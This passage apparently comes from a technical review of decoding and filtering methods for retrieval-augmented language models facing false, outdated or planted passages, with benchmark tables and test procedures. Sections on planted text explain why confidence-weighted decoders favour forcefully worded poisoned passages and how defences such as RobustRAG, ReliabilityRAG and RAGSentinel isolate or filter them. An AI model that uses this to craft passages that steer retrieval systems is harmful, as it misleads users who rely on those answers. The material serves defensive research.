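Jin and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on three question sets with correct passages and three with false ones. The new sets are ConflictBank, which pairs facts from Wikidata with generated misleading evidence, and CounterFact, which they adapted from a benchmark for editing facts inside a model. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B when the user asks for the truth:

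| Question set | Passages | No passage | Ordinary decoding | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 35.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 62.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| SQuAD | Correct | 32.4 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| ConflictBank | False | 56.4 | 15.0 | 50.2 |
| NQ-Swap | False | 70.0 | 27.0 | 71.5 |
| CounterFact | False | 84.6 | 10.0 | 75.4 |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose by 65.4 points on CounterFact and fell by 0.6 to 4.0 points on the sets with correct passages. Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 gained 13 to 53 points on the sets with false passages and lost 1.4 to 7.2 on the sets with correct ones. Averaged over the three sets of each kind, the gains outweigh the losses for Qwen3-32B if more than about 5% of its passages are false in this way. For the other four models, the threshold is between 9% and 15%. The NQ-Swap scores are less precise than the rest.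 Jin and colleagues describe 500 questions per set, but every NQ-Swap score is a multiple of half a point, which fits a sample of 200.

The model's existing knowledge roughly limits these gains. Mistral 7B answered only 39.4% of the ConflictBank questions correctly without a passage, and the method brought its accuracy to 37.0%. A system that answers questions about private or obscure facts would have little correct knowledge to recover, however well the decoder detected the conflict.

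The method also needs a stable estimate of what the model knows. With a single memory prompt, performance fell from 73.7% to 54.5% on false passages but rose from 81.4% to 85.5% on correct ones, so the decoder seems to have intervened less often.

Removing only the setting for the user's purpose lowered accuracy on false passages from 73.7% to 63.1% when users wanted the truth, and from 90.1% to 83.4% when they wanted the passage's answer. With the setting, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered answer on NQ-Swap 81.0% of the time under a strict instruction, up from 63.0% under ordinary decoding.

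Knowing the user's purpose does not reveal whether a particular passage is true. The starting value of 0.3 is a fixed guess about how far to trust passages when the user wants the truth, so someone who asks about a recent appointment gets the same pull towards the model's memory as someone whose passage is a hoax. When Jin and colleagues varied this value and the maximum strength, settings that recovered more correct answers when passages were false still lost more when passages were correct. The models could not answer many of the questions with correct passages unaided, and the scores do not separate confident errors from guesses. The loss on confident errors could therefore be larger than the average loss.

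### Whether the passage contains the answer

A decoder can also compare a finished answer with the words of the passage. In Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues use contrast only when this comparison fails:

1. The model answers with the passage in the prompt. If the answer appears in the passage as an unbroken run of words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, the system returns it.
2. Otherwise the model answers once without the passage, and the system keeps that answer for use as a veto.
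3. The model generates a replacement with CAD at a passage weight of 2. If that fails the checks, it generates another by contrasting with an instruction to ignore the passage, at a weight of 3. The system returns the first replacement that appears in the passage and passes the veto.
4. If neither passes both checks, the system returns the first one that the veto allows, or else the original answer.

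For free-form questions, the veto rejects a replacement that repeats the closed-book answer if the passage does not contain that answer. For multiple-choice questions, it rejects the closed-book option if another option matches the passage better.

The first step is there because contrast damages answers the passage already supports. Lee and colleagues split CAD's average change on ordinary passages into two parts. Answers found in the passage lost 3.4 points and the remaining answers gained 1.3, for a net loss of 2.1. Keeping the supported answers unchanged avoids the 3.4-point loss while preserving the gain on the others.

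Averaged over six models, the full procedure raised the score from 60.3 to 72.8 on counterfactual passages, where the altered answer counts as correct, and from 74.7 to 77.0 on ordinary passages. CAD alone scored 68.1 on counterfactual passages and 72.6 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, the full procedure turned 4 of 24,639 correct first answers into errors. In all four cases, the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". The procedure accepted more than 80% of first answers on ordinary passages without further work, so it took 1.30 times as long as plain sampling in a test with Qwen3-8B.

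Some of the gain comes from tidier wording. When Qwen2.5-32B judged whether answers were correct in meaning, the gain was 3.9 points on NQ-Swap and 0.3 on ordinary passages. With Gemma 4, a more lenient judge, the NQ-Swap gain was 7.1 points.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether matching words is a better trigger than confidence. They used each of several signals to select the same number of first answers, then replaced those answers with CAD's.

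| Signal for selecting answers | Average gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Answer does not appear in the passage | 3.6 |
| Low probability of the answer | 2.2 |
| Small rise in probability from adding the passage | 2.0 |
| Separate model finds no support in the passage | 1.7 |
| The model's own check finds no support | 1.4 |

On NQ-Swap, the word match flagged 99.5% of the answers that came from the unaltered passage, while answer probability, the separate model and the self-check caught only 54% to 55%. A well-remembered answer can have a high probability even when the passage gives a different one, but it still doesn't match the text.

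### Why the word match protects surprising evidence and false evidence equally

The word match ignores probabilities, so a passage can correct the model's answer even if the model gave the new answer a low probability without the passage. Confidence-based rules tend to lose such corrections. For example, if a passage names a new chief executive and the model repeats that name, the system accepts it. If the model gives the old name and the passage never mentions it, the system searches the text for a replacement.

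The method favors a false passage in the same way. In one published example, Qwen3-8B received an altered passage that dated Ireland's departure from the United Kingdom to 1971. Asked when Ireland gained independence, the model first answered 1922, the year in the original data. Since 1922 was not in the passage, the system replaced it with 1971, which counted as a success on NQ-Swap. Lee and colleagues warn that an answer supported by a passage may still be wrong, and they advise users to assess the source.

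Near-miss passages also pass the test, because it checks whether the words occur, not whether they answer the question. For example, a passage about an announcement in 1978 counts as support for 1978 as the year the United States normalised relations with China. On ordinary passages, 15% of the accepted first answers shared less than half their wording with a correct answer. The procedure suits contracts, company policies and vetted collections, provided the answers are short. Long answers that paraphrase the text would need a different test.

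In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) train two encoders to make a subtler comparison, using paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements generated from Wikidata facts. The first encoder places statements on the same topic close together, even when they contradict each other, while the second does so only for statements of the same fact. The method also estimates whether the language model can answer the question unaided. A small network converts the three resulting scores into vectors and places them before the prompt as extra input, and the language model then decodes as usual.

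Compared with prompting alone, the method reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode a model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points. Replacing 30% of the retrieved text with distractors lowered its exact match by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 points for prompting. It is less clear how the second encoder would recognise a false date, because the signal Ye and colleagues define compares the passage with the question, and a question about when something happened does not state the date. The encoder also learned from a fixed set of facts, which can become outdated, as a model's memory can.

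### Comparing several passages

A retriever usually returns several passages, and a single prompt that contains all of them hides which one produced the answer. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, run the model on each passage separately and give more weight to the passages that make it more certain. With H for the entropy of the prediction from a passage:

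weight of passage j = exp(−H_j / τ) / sum over all passages of exp(−H / τ)

log combined(y) = sum over passages of weight_j × log passage_j(y) + constant

Lowering τ shifts weight towards passages whose predictions have lower entropy. If two passages give predictions with entropies of 0.3 and 0.8, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.25. At τ = 0.1, the first passage's weight is more than 0.99.

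The second stage applies CAD with the combined prediction in place of the passage prediction. Qiu and colleagues take the memory prediction from whichever of the network's upper layers gives the most uncertain one, because the final layer can give a plausible word such a small probability that subtracting the logarithm of that probability pushes the word to the top.

They tested both stages on four question sets with 5, 10 and 20 retrieved passages. The figures are average changes in exact match compared with putting all the passages in one prompt:

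| Model | Weighting by entropy | Weighting plus contrast with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +2.50 | +11.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | +1.70 | +3.18 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.32 | +4.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.00 | +1.17 |

Contrast with memory greatly helped Llama 2 7B at a passage weight of 6 but made almost no difference to the two newer models. Comparing the passages helped all four models on average, although Llama 3 8B lost up to three points on Natural Questions. In a separate test, each question came with one passage that contained the answer and many similar ones that did not. The retriever's similarity score ranked the useful passage above a distractor only about 57% of the time, so entropy supplied information that the search ranking lacked.

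These distractors lacked the answer, and a passage without the answer leaves the model unsure. Passages that state different answers are harder to handle. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for that case, DRQA. It contains 568 invented facts about companies, such as a grocery chain cutting food waste by 8% in one quarter. Each question comes with one current document that has the answer, along with false, outdated and irrelevant ones. None of the models could answer any question from memory, so comparison with a no-retrieval run doesn't help here.

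Their method contrasts documents with each other:

1. Before decoding, the model reads each document alone and judges whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is the document score q.
2. At each token, the model makes a separate prediction from each document. A score c from 0 to 1 measures how sharp that prediction is.
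3. The decoder picks the documents with the highest and lowest totals of q + c, and calls the difference between the totals ε.
4. It adds ε times the difference between their logits to the logits from the full prompt:

score(y) = full-prompt logit + ε × (best document's logit − worst document's logit)

Suppose a report that gives a figure of 8% has a total of 1.4 and a chat message containing a guess of 6% has a total of 0.8, so ε is 0.6. With the full prompt, "8" has a logit of 4.0 and "6" has a logit of 4.5, so ordinary decoding picks "6". If the logit of "8" is 6.0 with the report alone and 2.0 with the message alone, its score rises to 4.0 + 0.6 × (6.0 − 2.0) = 6.4. If the logit of "6" is 2.0 with the report alone and 5.0 with the message alone, its score falls to 4.5 + 0.6 × (2.0 − 5.0) = 2.7.

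The percentages of correct answers on DRQA with five documents were:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | Dual-confidence decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.44 | 10.92 | 16.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.78 | 17.78 | 21.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14.96 | 15.49 | 20.25 |

The method gained less with ten documents, where the best score was 13.03. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and two other public datasets, it scored between 0 and 1.7 points above ordinary decoding. It takes a lot of compute, because each token requires one model run per document plus one for the full prompt.

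Almost all the benefit came from asking whether a document was sufficient. When Li and colleagues chose the two documents by c alone, Qwen3.5-2B's score with five documents fell by 6.34 points, to below that of ordinary decoding. Choosing them at random lowered the score by only 3.88 points, so a sharp prediction was a worse guide than chance to which document to believe. Li and colleagues suggest that a misleading document can still make the model confident about the next token, even though their false documents contained tentative wording.

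The sufficiency score also has a weakness, because it can be high for an outdated document. A document that gives last year's figure contains enough information to answer the question, and nothing in it reveals that a newer document exists. In DRQA, the date is the only sign that a document is outdated, but the model computes each score from one document at a time and sees the dates together only in the full prompt. This may be one reason why even the best system answered nearly four in five questions wrongly.

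### Confident text that someone planted

An accidental error and a planted one can produce the same probabilities, but someone who plants a passage words it to elicit a particular answer. Confidence rules favor any text that makes the model certain, whether or not the text is true. In the more forceful version of the two-date example, which took no special skill to write, the entropy rule, ARR and No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding all chose the false year.

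Weighting several passages by confidence can make the problem worse. Suppose each honest passage gives "1979" a probability of 0.65 and "1978" 0.25, while one planted passage gives "1979" 0.04 and "1978" 0.94. A third token gets the remaining probability in each case. If the decoder weights the passages equally, four honest passages are enough to make "1979" more likely than "1978". With the entropy weights of Qiu and colleagues at τ = 0.25, the planted passage gets almost eleven times the weight of each honest one, so it would take 36 honest passages.

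Planted text also makes the statistics used to set a decoder's weights less reliable. An operator might find that the passages are right in 80% of conflicts and set the passage weight accordingly. That figure reflects ordinary errors, which are spread across all kinds of questions. An attacker can target a single question, and the passages for that question may then be wrong every time while the overall figure barely changes.

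### Agreement among independent passages

Counting passages is an alternative to measuring confidence, but it works only if their errors are independent. Suppose five web pages each have an 80% chance of being right, and the majority answer wins. If the pages err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five copied the same original, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single page. If one person wrote three of the five, that person can choose the majority answer.

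*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence against planted text. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer, whereas in a shared prompt it can influence how the model reads the other passages.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep the isolation but change how the answers are combined:

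1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. Passages that lead to "I don't know" drop out.
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked search results.
4. The language model answers from that set.

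Search rank adds information that the two predictions lack. Shen and colleagues argue that two decades of work on resisting manipulation have made the top search positions harder to capture than the lower ones. They prove that if planted passages make up at most a fifth of the results and the contradiction model rarely errs, the chance that the filter keeps a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of results grows. If the contradiction model never errs, the filter works against any minority of planted passages.

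In one test, the planted passage contained instructions to the language model and was the first of ten results from Natural Questions. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the filter, accuracy was 59.6%. When no passage was planted, the filter lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for passages with planted false statements.

Most of the retrieved passages can be wrong even if nobody wrote them to mislead. For example, after a company changes its chief executive, one new page may contradict nine old ones. The filter then keeps the nine old pages, because they form the largest consistent set, and discards the new page before the model reads it. A vote among passages can therefore favour outdated information, just as a decoder that favours memory can. Both methods may make the same errors, because the model probably learned from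 pages much like the nine old ones.

### Comparing runs inside a separate encoder

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, bring the comparison with a no-retrieval run to the problem of planted passages. They use the internal state of a separate, openly available encoder instead of token probabilities:

shift_i = state(question with passage i) − state(question alone)

All the shifts share a component because the passages concern the same topic. The method removes this component by subtracting the average shift, then looks for passages whose remaining shift points away from the majority. It finds the centre of the majority with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, which a minority cannot move far. The language model receives only the passages closest to this centre, at most half of the total. These steps use only the encoder, so the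 method suits commercial models that return only text, for which contrastive decoding is impossible.

Quan and colleagues compared it with several other defences. RobustRAG isolates passages. Astute RAG and TrustRAG both draw on the model's own knowledge to judge what the retriever returned. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted passage among ten:

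| Defence | Accuracy, nothing planted | Accuracy, one planted | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 56% | 38% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 71% | 14% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 9% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% |

RAGSentinel let through the fewest planted answers, but the two defences that use the model's memory gave a larger number of correct answers. Memory is a good check on the passages when the answers are as widely known as they are here. It would not help on a set like DRQA, whereas comparing passages with one another does not depend on what the model knows.

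With no passages planted, the filter lowered Mistral 7B's score by at most 5 points on any of the three question sets, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 7 on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions. HotpotQA's questions need two paragraphs, so discarding at least half of the passages is likely to remove evidence.

Protection also weakens as planted passages approach half of the results. With four or more planted passages among ten, Mistral 7B gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. With five, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

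Quan and colleagues argue that asserting a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder's state that careful wording cannot remove. Their proof assumes that planted passages are a minority and that their shifts are clearly separate from the rest, and they acknowledge that the second condition will not hold for every false document. Their experiments show that the encoder can detect a passage that disagrees with the majority, but not that it can detect falsehood, because the majority in every test was benign. A single correct passage among outdated ones would presumably stand out too.

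### Dates and approved sources

Information about a passage's origin, such as its date, does not depend on how persuasive the passage is. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measured how often outdated documents replace a model's correct answer. This happened on 16 of 66 questions with GPT-4o and 27 of 77 with Claude. A rule that prefers the most recent document reduced both counts to zero when the current document had the right date.

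These zeros are not a realistic estimate, according to the paper. In a harder test with one current and two outdated documents per question, a ranking that used dates chose the current document more often than plain search in 8 of 12 imperfect conditions. When the dates were wrong, it never chose the current document in any subject area, which was worse than ignoring dates. Favoring recent documents also does not protect against a new document that is false.

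A stricter approach is to allow only documents on an approved list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system for building regulations that removes any document missing from such a list, without needing to check whether its content is false. In one run with this defense, the search still found about 55 planted pieces of text per affected question, but none of the 2,876 pieces that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

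The same system has a second safeguard, which checks each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cites and withholds the answer if it cannot confirm the sentence. It withheld answers to 76% of all questions. In the main experiment, all of these refusals came from a failure to confirm a sentence, and none from finding a contradiction. The check mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, but it also withheld answers to 73% of the questions whose records nobody had tampered with.

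An operator can keep a list of approved documents for building regulations, but on the open web can at best estimate how reliable each source is. Intent-Guided Decoding could use this estimate to set its starting probability for trusting the passage. That probability is 0.3 when the user wants the truth, but it could instead depend on how often the source has been right in past conflicts. A well-kept company archive might start at 0.95 and an anonymous forum at 0.2. Jin and colleagues did not test this, and the estimates would need regular updating, because a source can become outdated or come under someone else's control while keeping the same name.

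## Testing a decoder before relying on it

The same decoding rule can help one model and harm another. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, ARR raised Llama 2 13B Chat's score by 10.5 points on resistance cases but lowered it by 17.8 on correction cases. For the base version of the model, the drop on correction cases was only about two points. Published results are therefore a poor substitute for testing with the model, prompts and kind of passages that the system will use.

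### A test procedure

1. Collect questions with known answers from the subjects the system will cover, and write each one in at least three wordings. Ask the model all of them without a passage.
2. Sort the questions into those the model gets right in every wording, those it gets wrong in every wording, and the rest.
3. Pair each question with two passages, one correct and one that states a false answer of the same type.
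4. Score the correction, resistance and agreement cases separately.
5. Add a set of true but surprising passages, which contradict an answer that the model gives firmly.
6. Run three simpler methods on the same questions: greedy decoding with the passage, closed-book answering, and greedy decoding with a prompt warning that the passage may be wrong.
7. Choose any thresholds or weights on one half of the questions and report scores on the other half.

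The fifth step works best with facts that changed after the model's training. It can also use questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer however they are worded, since these are firm errors rather than guesses. The passage should mention the old answer wherever a real report would, because Kortukov and colleagues found that models most often missed a correction when their own wrong answer appeared in the document.

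The sceptical prompt matters because the usual test prompts don't allow scepticism. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that repeats a false passage is following its instructions. That instruction may partly explain why ordinary decoding scores very low on their resistance cases. If a one-line warning protects the model as well as a new decoder does, the second run isn't worth the extra computation.

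Testing the model closed-book measures how much correct memory the decoder could recover, and it can also expose a scoring fault. Jiang and colleagues selected facts that Qwen2.5-7B knew, yet the model scored only 74.25 on them without a passage. The selection step accepted any output that contained the right answer, whereas the final score required an exact match. Using the same scoring rule in both steps avoids this mismatch.

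### How TriState-Bench assigns its cases

The procedure largely follows TriState-Bench, a benchmark Jiang and colleagues built to compare decoders. They took its subjects from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, rather than asking a language model to invent questions. A language model tends to pick famous subjects, which would have left too few facts that the tested models get wrong. The answers are people, places or scientific terms, which Jiang and colleagues chose for variety, for instance by sampling people across occupations and eras.

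They then ran a web search for each subject and kept the subject only if the results contained the answer and did not come from forums or similar sites. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote the results as a uniform passage and listed other acceptable names for the answer. The false version names another entity of the same type as the answer. One such passage gives John Adams's real dates of birth and death but says he was the first president of the United States, from 1789 to 1797. The final collection has 6,471 facts, each with three wordings of the question.

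The labels depend on the model. For each wording, the model gives one greedy answer and several randomly sampled ones. A wording counts as known if the greedy answer is right and enough of the samples agree, and as unknown if the greedy answer is wrong and few samples are right. The benchmark includes a fact only if all three wordings are known or all three are unknown. Each case has 400 questions. The resistance and agreement cases both use known facts, so they differ only in the passage.

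The strict selection gives clean cases but leaves out facts that a model answers inconsistently. A real system will encounter many of these, so they should be tested as a separate group. The benchmark also has no near-miss, outdated or irrelevant passages. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points for a score near 50% and three for a score near 90%, so detecting small differences requires more questions.

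### What one average can hide

Suppose a test with equal numbers of each case gives these invented scores:

| Decoder | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 90 | 10 | 90 | 63 |
| Decoder that restrains the passage | 70 | 45 | 90 | 68 |

The second decoder scores five points higher on average. It gains 35 points on resistance but loses 20 where the passage corrects the model, so by the break-even formula it is the better choice only where the passage is right in fewer than 64% of conflicts.

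An average score can also make amplification look better than it is. In *AdaCAD*, CAD scored 71.8 overall on a mixture of altered and agreeing passages, compared with 69.9 for ordinary decoding, even though it scored 24 points lower than ordinary decoding on the agreeing passages.

### What to record for each question

The most useful record shows how many of ordinary decoding's wrong answers the contrastive decoder corrected and how many of its right answers it made wrong. A net gain of nine correct answers in 400 could come from nine corrections and no new errors, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. It could also come from 60 corrections and 51 new errors, in which case the decoder changed more than a quarter of the answers and the gain could easily be due to chance.

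The test should record answer length, because a high passage weight can make answers run on or stop early. It should also count refusals separately. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write biographies from supplied lists of claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.1% when the claims were about the right person and 1.0% when another famous name replaced that person's. The second score was low mainly because the model declined to write false statements, but it would be easy to mistake for an inability to use the text.

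Each remaining wrong answer should be sorted by whether it matches the passage, the model's closed-book answer, or neither. Answers that match neither show damage from the decoder itself, such as a name cut in half or a date assembled from two sources. If these become more common in cases where the passage and the closed-book answer agree, the decoder is causing errors where there was no conflict to resolve.

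### Why published scores disagree

Llama 3 8B with CoCoA scored 90.40 on TriviaQA in *CoCoA* but 39.00 in tests by Jiang and colleagues. With ordinary decoding, it scored 85.70 and 54.40 respectively, so much of the gap between the two papers exists even without contrastive decoding. The table shows the exact-match scores for all five decoders, with the change from ordinary decoding in brackets.

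| Decoding | *AdaCAD* and *CoCoA* | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.70 | 54.40 |
| CAD | 40.20 (−45.5) | 18.55 (−35.9) |
| COIECD | 83.10 (−2.6) | 33.95 (−20.5) |
| AdaCAD | 82.50 (−3.2) | 51.25 (−3.2) |
| CoCoA | 90.40 (+4.7) | 39.00 (−15.4) |

The first four scores in the middle column come from *AdaCAD*. *CoCoA* reports the same scores to the last digit, so the two papers almost certainly share one set of measurements.

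The choice of questions can't explain the gap. All three papers take their questions from the TriviaQA validation set. *AdaCAD* and *CoCoA* use a random sample of 1,000, and Jiang and colleagues use one of 2,000. Scores on samples of that size would normally differ by a few points at most. On TabMWP, a set of arithmetic problems about tables, all three used the same 1,000 official questions, and ordinary decoding with Llama 3 8B still scored 52.20 in one set-up and 29.50 in the other.

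The prompts give almost the same instruction but place it differently. *AdaCAD* and *CoCoA* put the passage first and then refer to the references "above", while Jiang and colleagues put the instruction first. Base models can be sensitive to such changes, but none of the papers tests how much this difference matters.

Differences in where the output stops and how the answer is extracted are more likely causes. Jiang and colleagues stop the answer after 32 tokens and say they score exact match on its first line. *AdaCAD* reports exact match without stating a length limit or how it extracts the answer, and *CoCoA* uses the same evaluation scripts. If those scripts count a longer output as correct when it contains the right answer, they would give much higher scores.

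Jiang and colleagues' word-overlap score for ordinary decoding, 64.46, fits that explanation. It is about 10 points above their exact-match score. If the 31 points missing from exact match were all right answers inside longer text, those answers would need an average overlap of 0.32 to account for the 10-point difference. That is close to the 0.33 that a one-word answer in a five-word output gets. This doesn't prove the explanation, because partly correct answers also earn overlap. Jiang and colleagues also cut passages at 4,064 tokens, which could remove the answer from a long TriviaQA document, though not from a short table.

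Another problem with CoCoA is that its effect changes from a gain to a loss. Jiang and colleagues ran the public code, which fixes the passage weight at 1.5, so its scores should equal those of CAD at a strength of 0.5. On TriState-Bench, the scores match exactly for Llama 2 13B, but on correction cases with Mistral 7B the code scored 55.50 and CAD scored 87.00. Something else must have differed between those runs, so the 39.00 may not reflect only a weight of 1.5 either.

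Some findings hold in both set-ups: CAD at full strength badly damages answers from supporting passages, and AdaCAD lowers their score by about three points. But the scores can't be used to rank decoders across papers. Anyone adopting one of these methods should first try to reproduce the paper's score for ordinary decoding. If their score is 30 points off, they have little reason to expect the published improvement.

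### Access to the logits

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the logits for the whole vocabulary, but many commercial interfaces return only text, a limitation that both *AdaCAD* and *CoCoA* acknowledge. The method also requires an interface that lets both prompts continue the same partial answer. Access varies between models and can change, so it is worth checking the documentation for the exact model before designing a system around the method.

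An interface that returns only the most probable tokens can be adequate for reducing a passage's influence but is unsafe for amplifying it. Suppose "1978" has a probability of 0.60 with the passage but is missing from the no-retrieval list, whose last entry has a probability of 0.01. Its memory probability could then be anything up to 0.01. At a weight of 0.5, its score is at most √(0.60 × 0.01), or 0.08, which is often low enough to rule it out. At a weight of 2, its score is at least 0.60² / 0.01, or 36, and has no upper limit.

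Most of the models in these tests are open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the questions are in English with answers of a few words. Claims about other languages, larger models and other kinds of output need separate evidence.

### Long answers

Most tests on longer text measure how faithful a decoder keeps the model to a document that is assumed to be right. For meeting and interview summaries, *AdaCAD* used AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source. Llama 3 70B scored 76.7 with ordinary decoding, 83.9 with CAD and 85.1 with AdaCAD. The instruction-tuned version gained much less, from 78.6 to 81.2 with AdaCAD. Amplification can also cause errors in a summary. When asked about a city budget item, the model with CAD continued the transcript and invented a speaker who introduced himself as the city manager.

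*CoCoA* tested multi-sentence answers on five question sets. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the average share of statements supported by the documents rose from 75.9% to 76.4% with CAD and to 79.5% with CoCoA.

He and colleagues tested CAD with Llama 3.1 8B on harder material. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers each, they split five retrieved Wikipedia passages into separate claims and gave the model the list. CAD raised the share of accepted answers that appeared in the output from 52.5% to 56.2%. On another task, the model had to name people of a given occupation born in a given place, using claims that a larger model had generated and checked. Factual precision went from 65.9% to 63.6%, a change well within the margin of error. A version of the same model trained to stay within supplied claims scored higher on both tasks, at 61.5% and 86.0%.

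None of these results shows how well a decoder limits the influence of a false passage over an answer of several paragraphs. One sentence in such an answer may come from the passage and the next from the model's memory, so a single score for the whole text would hide the mixture. A tester can split the answer into claims, as He et al. do, and check each one against the passage and an independent record of the facts.

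### Agents that search several times

An agent decides what to search for, reads the result and decides again, so one altered word can change which passages it sees later. Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested this with ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written thoughts and searches. They used 500 questions from each of three sets that require facts from several documents. These are the word-overlap scores:

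| Question set | Qwen2-7B, ordinary | Qwen2-7B, CAD | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Llama 3 8B, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.5 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 27.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.1 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| MuSiQue | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.2 |

On all three sets, CAD improved Qwen's results and worsened Llama's. In one case where CAD helped, Qwen had to name the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal. With ordinary decoding, it named Pepin's father, Ansegisel, and stopped. With CAD, it inferred that the answer was Ansegisel's father and searched again.

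Qwen's gain on HotpotQA may come mainly from finishing more attempts rather than from better reading. With ordinary decoding, only 47.9% of its attempts reached a final answer in the required format, and CAD raised that to 74.5%. If unfinished attempts score zero, finished ones averaged about 41 with ordinary decoding and 38 with CAD. The extra finished questions may have been harder, but the figures are not evidence that CAD improved the answers themselves. DoLa, which contrasts the network's later layers with its earlier ones and uses no run without the passage, scored higher than CAD overall, at 32.6.

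The benefit also depended on finding the right text. When Murphy and colleagues replaced the agent with a single search that returned one paragraph, CAD lowered the score for both models on all three sets. On HotpotQA, that paragraph contained the answer only 27.8% of the time, and Qwen's score fell from 27.0 to 21.7. A test of an agent should therefore record its searches, whether they found the answer, and how many attempts finished, as well as the final score. These experiments used amplification with two small models from 2024, so they provide little evidence about restraint or current agents.

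### Models that reason before answering

He and colleagues also tested three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models had to include every supplied claim and add no others. They averaged roughly 70% to 80% with ordinary decoding, on a score that penalises both omissions and additions. Ordinary models a quarter of their size scored similarly, at 69% to 77%, so reasoning alone did not keep the larger models to the supplied text. He and colleagues ran CAD only on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show how it would affect a reasoning model.

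Long reasoning can expose the no-retrieval run to the passage's content, because both runs have to continue the same text. Once the reasoning contains a sentence such as "the passage gives 1978", the run without the passage can use that sentence too. Its prediction for the final answer then no longer comes from memory alone, and the two runs may agree on 1978 whatever the passage weight. An agent's written thoughts can leak search results in the same way.

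A tester can check whether the model's reasoning has carried the passage's answer into the no-retrieval baseline by computing the baseline's prediction for the final answer twice, once with the reasoning in the prompt and once without it. If the two predictions differ mainly in the probability they give the passage's answer, it probably has. Leaving the reasoning out gives a cleaner measure of the model's memory but also discards any correct calculation, so a decoder that omits it needs a separate test on multi-step questions.
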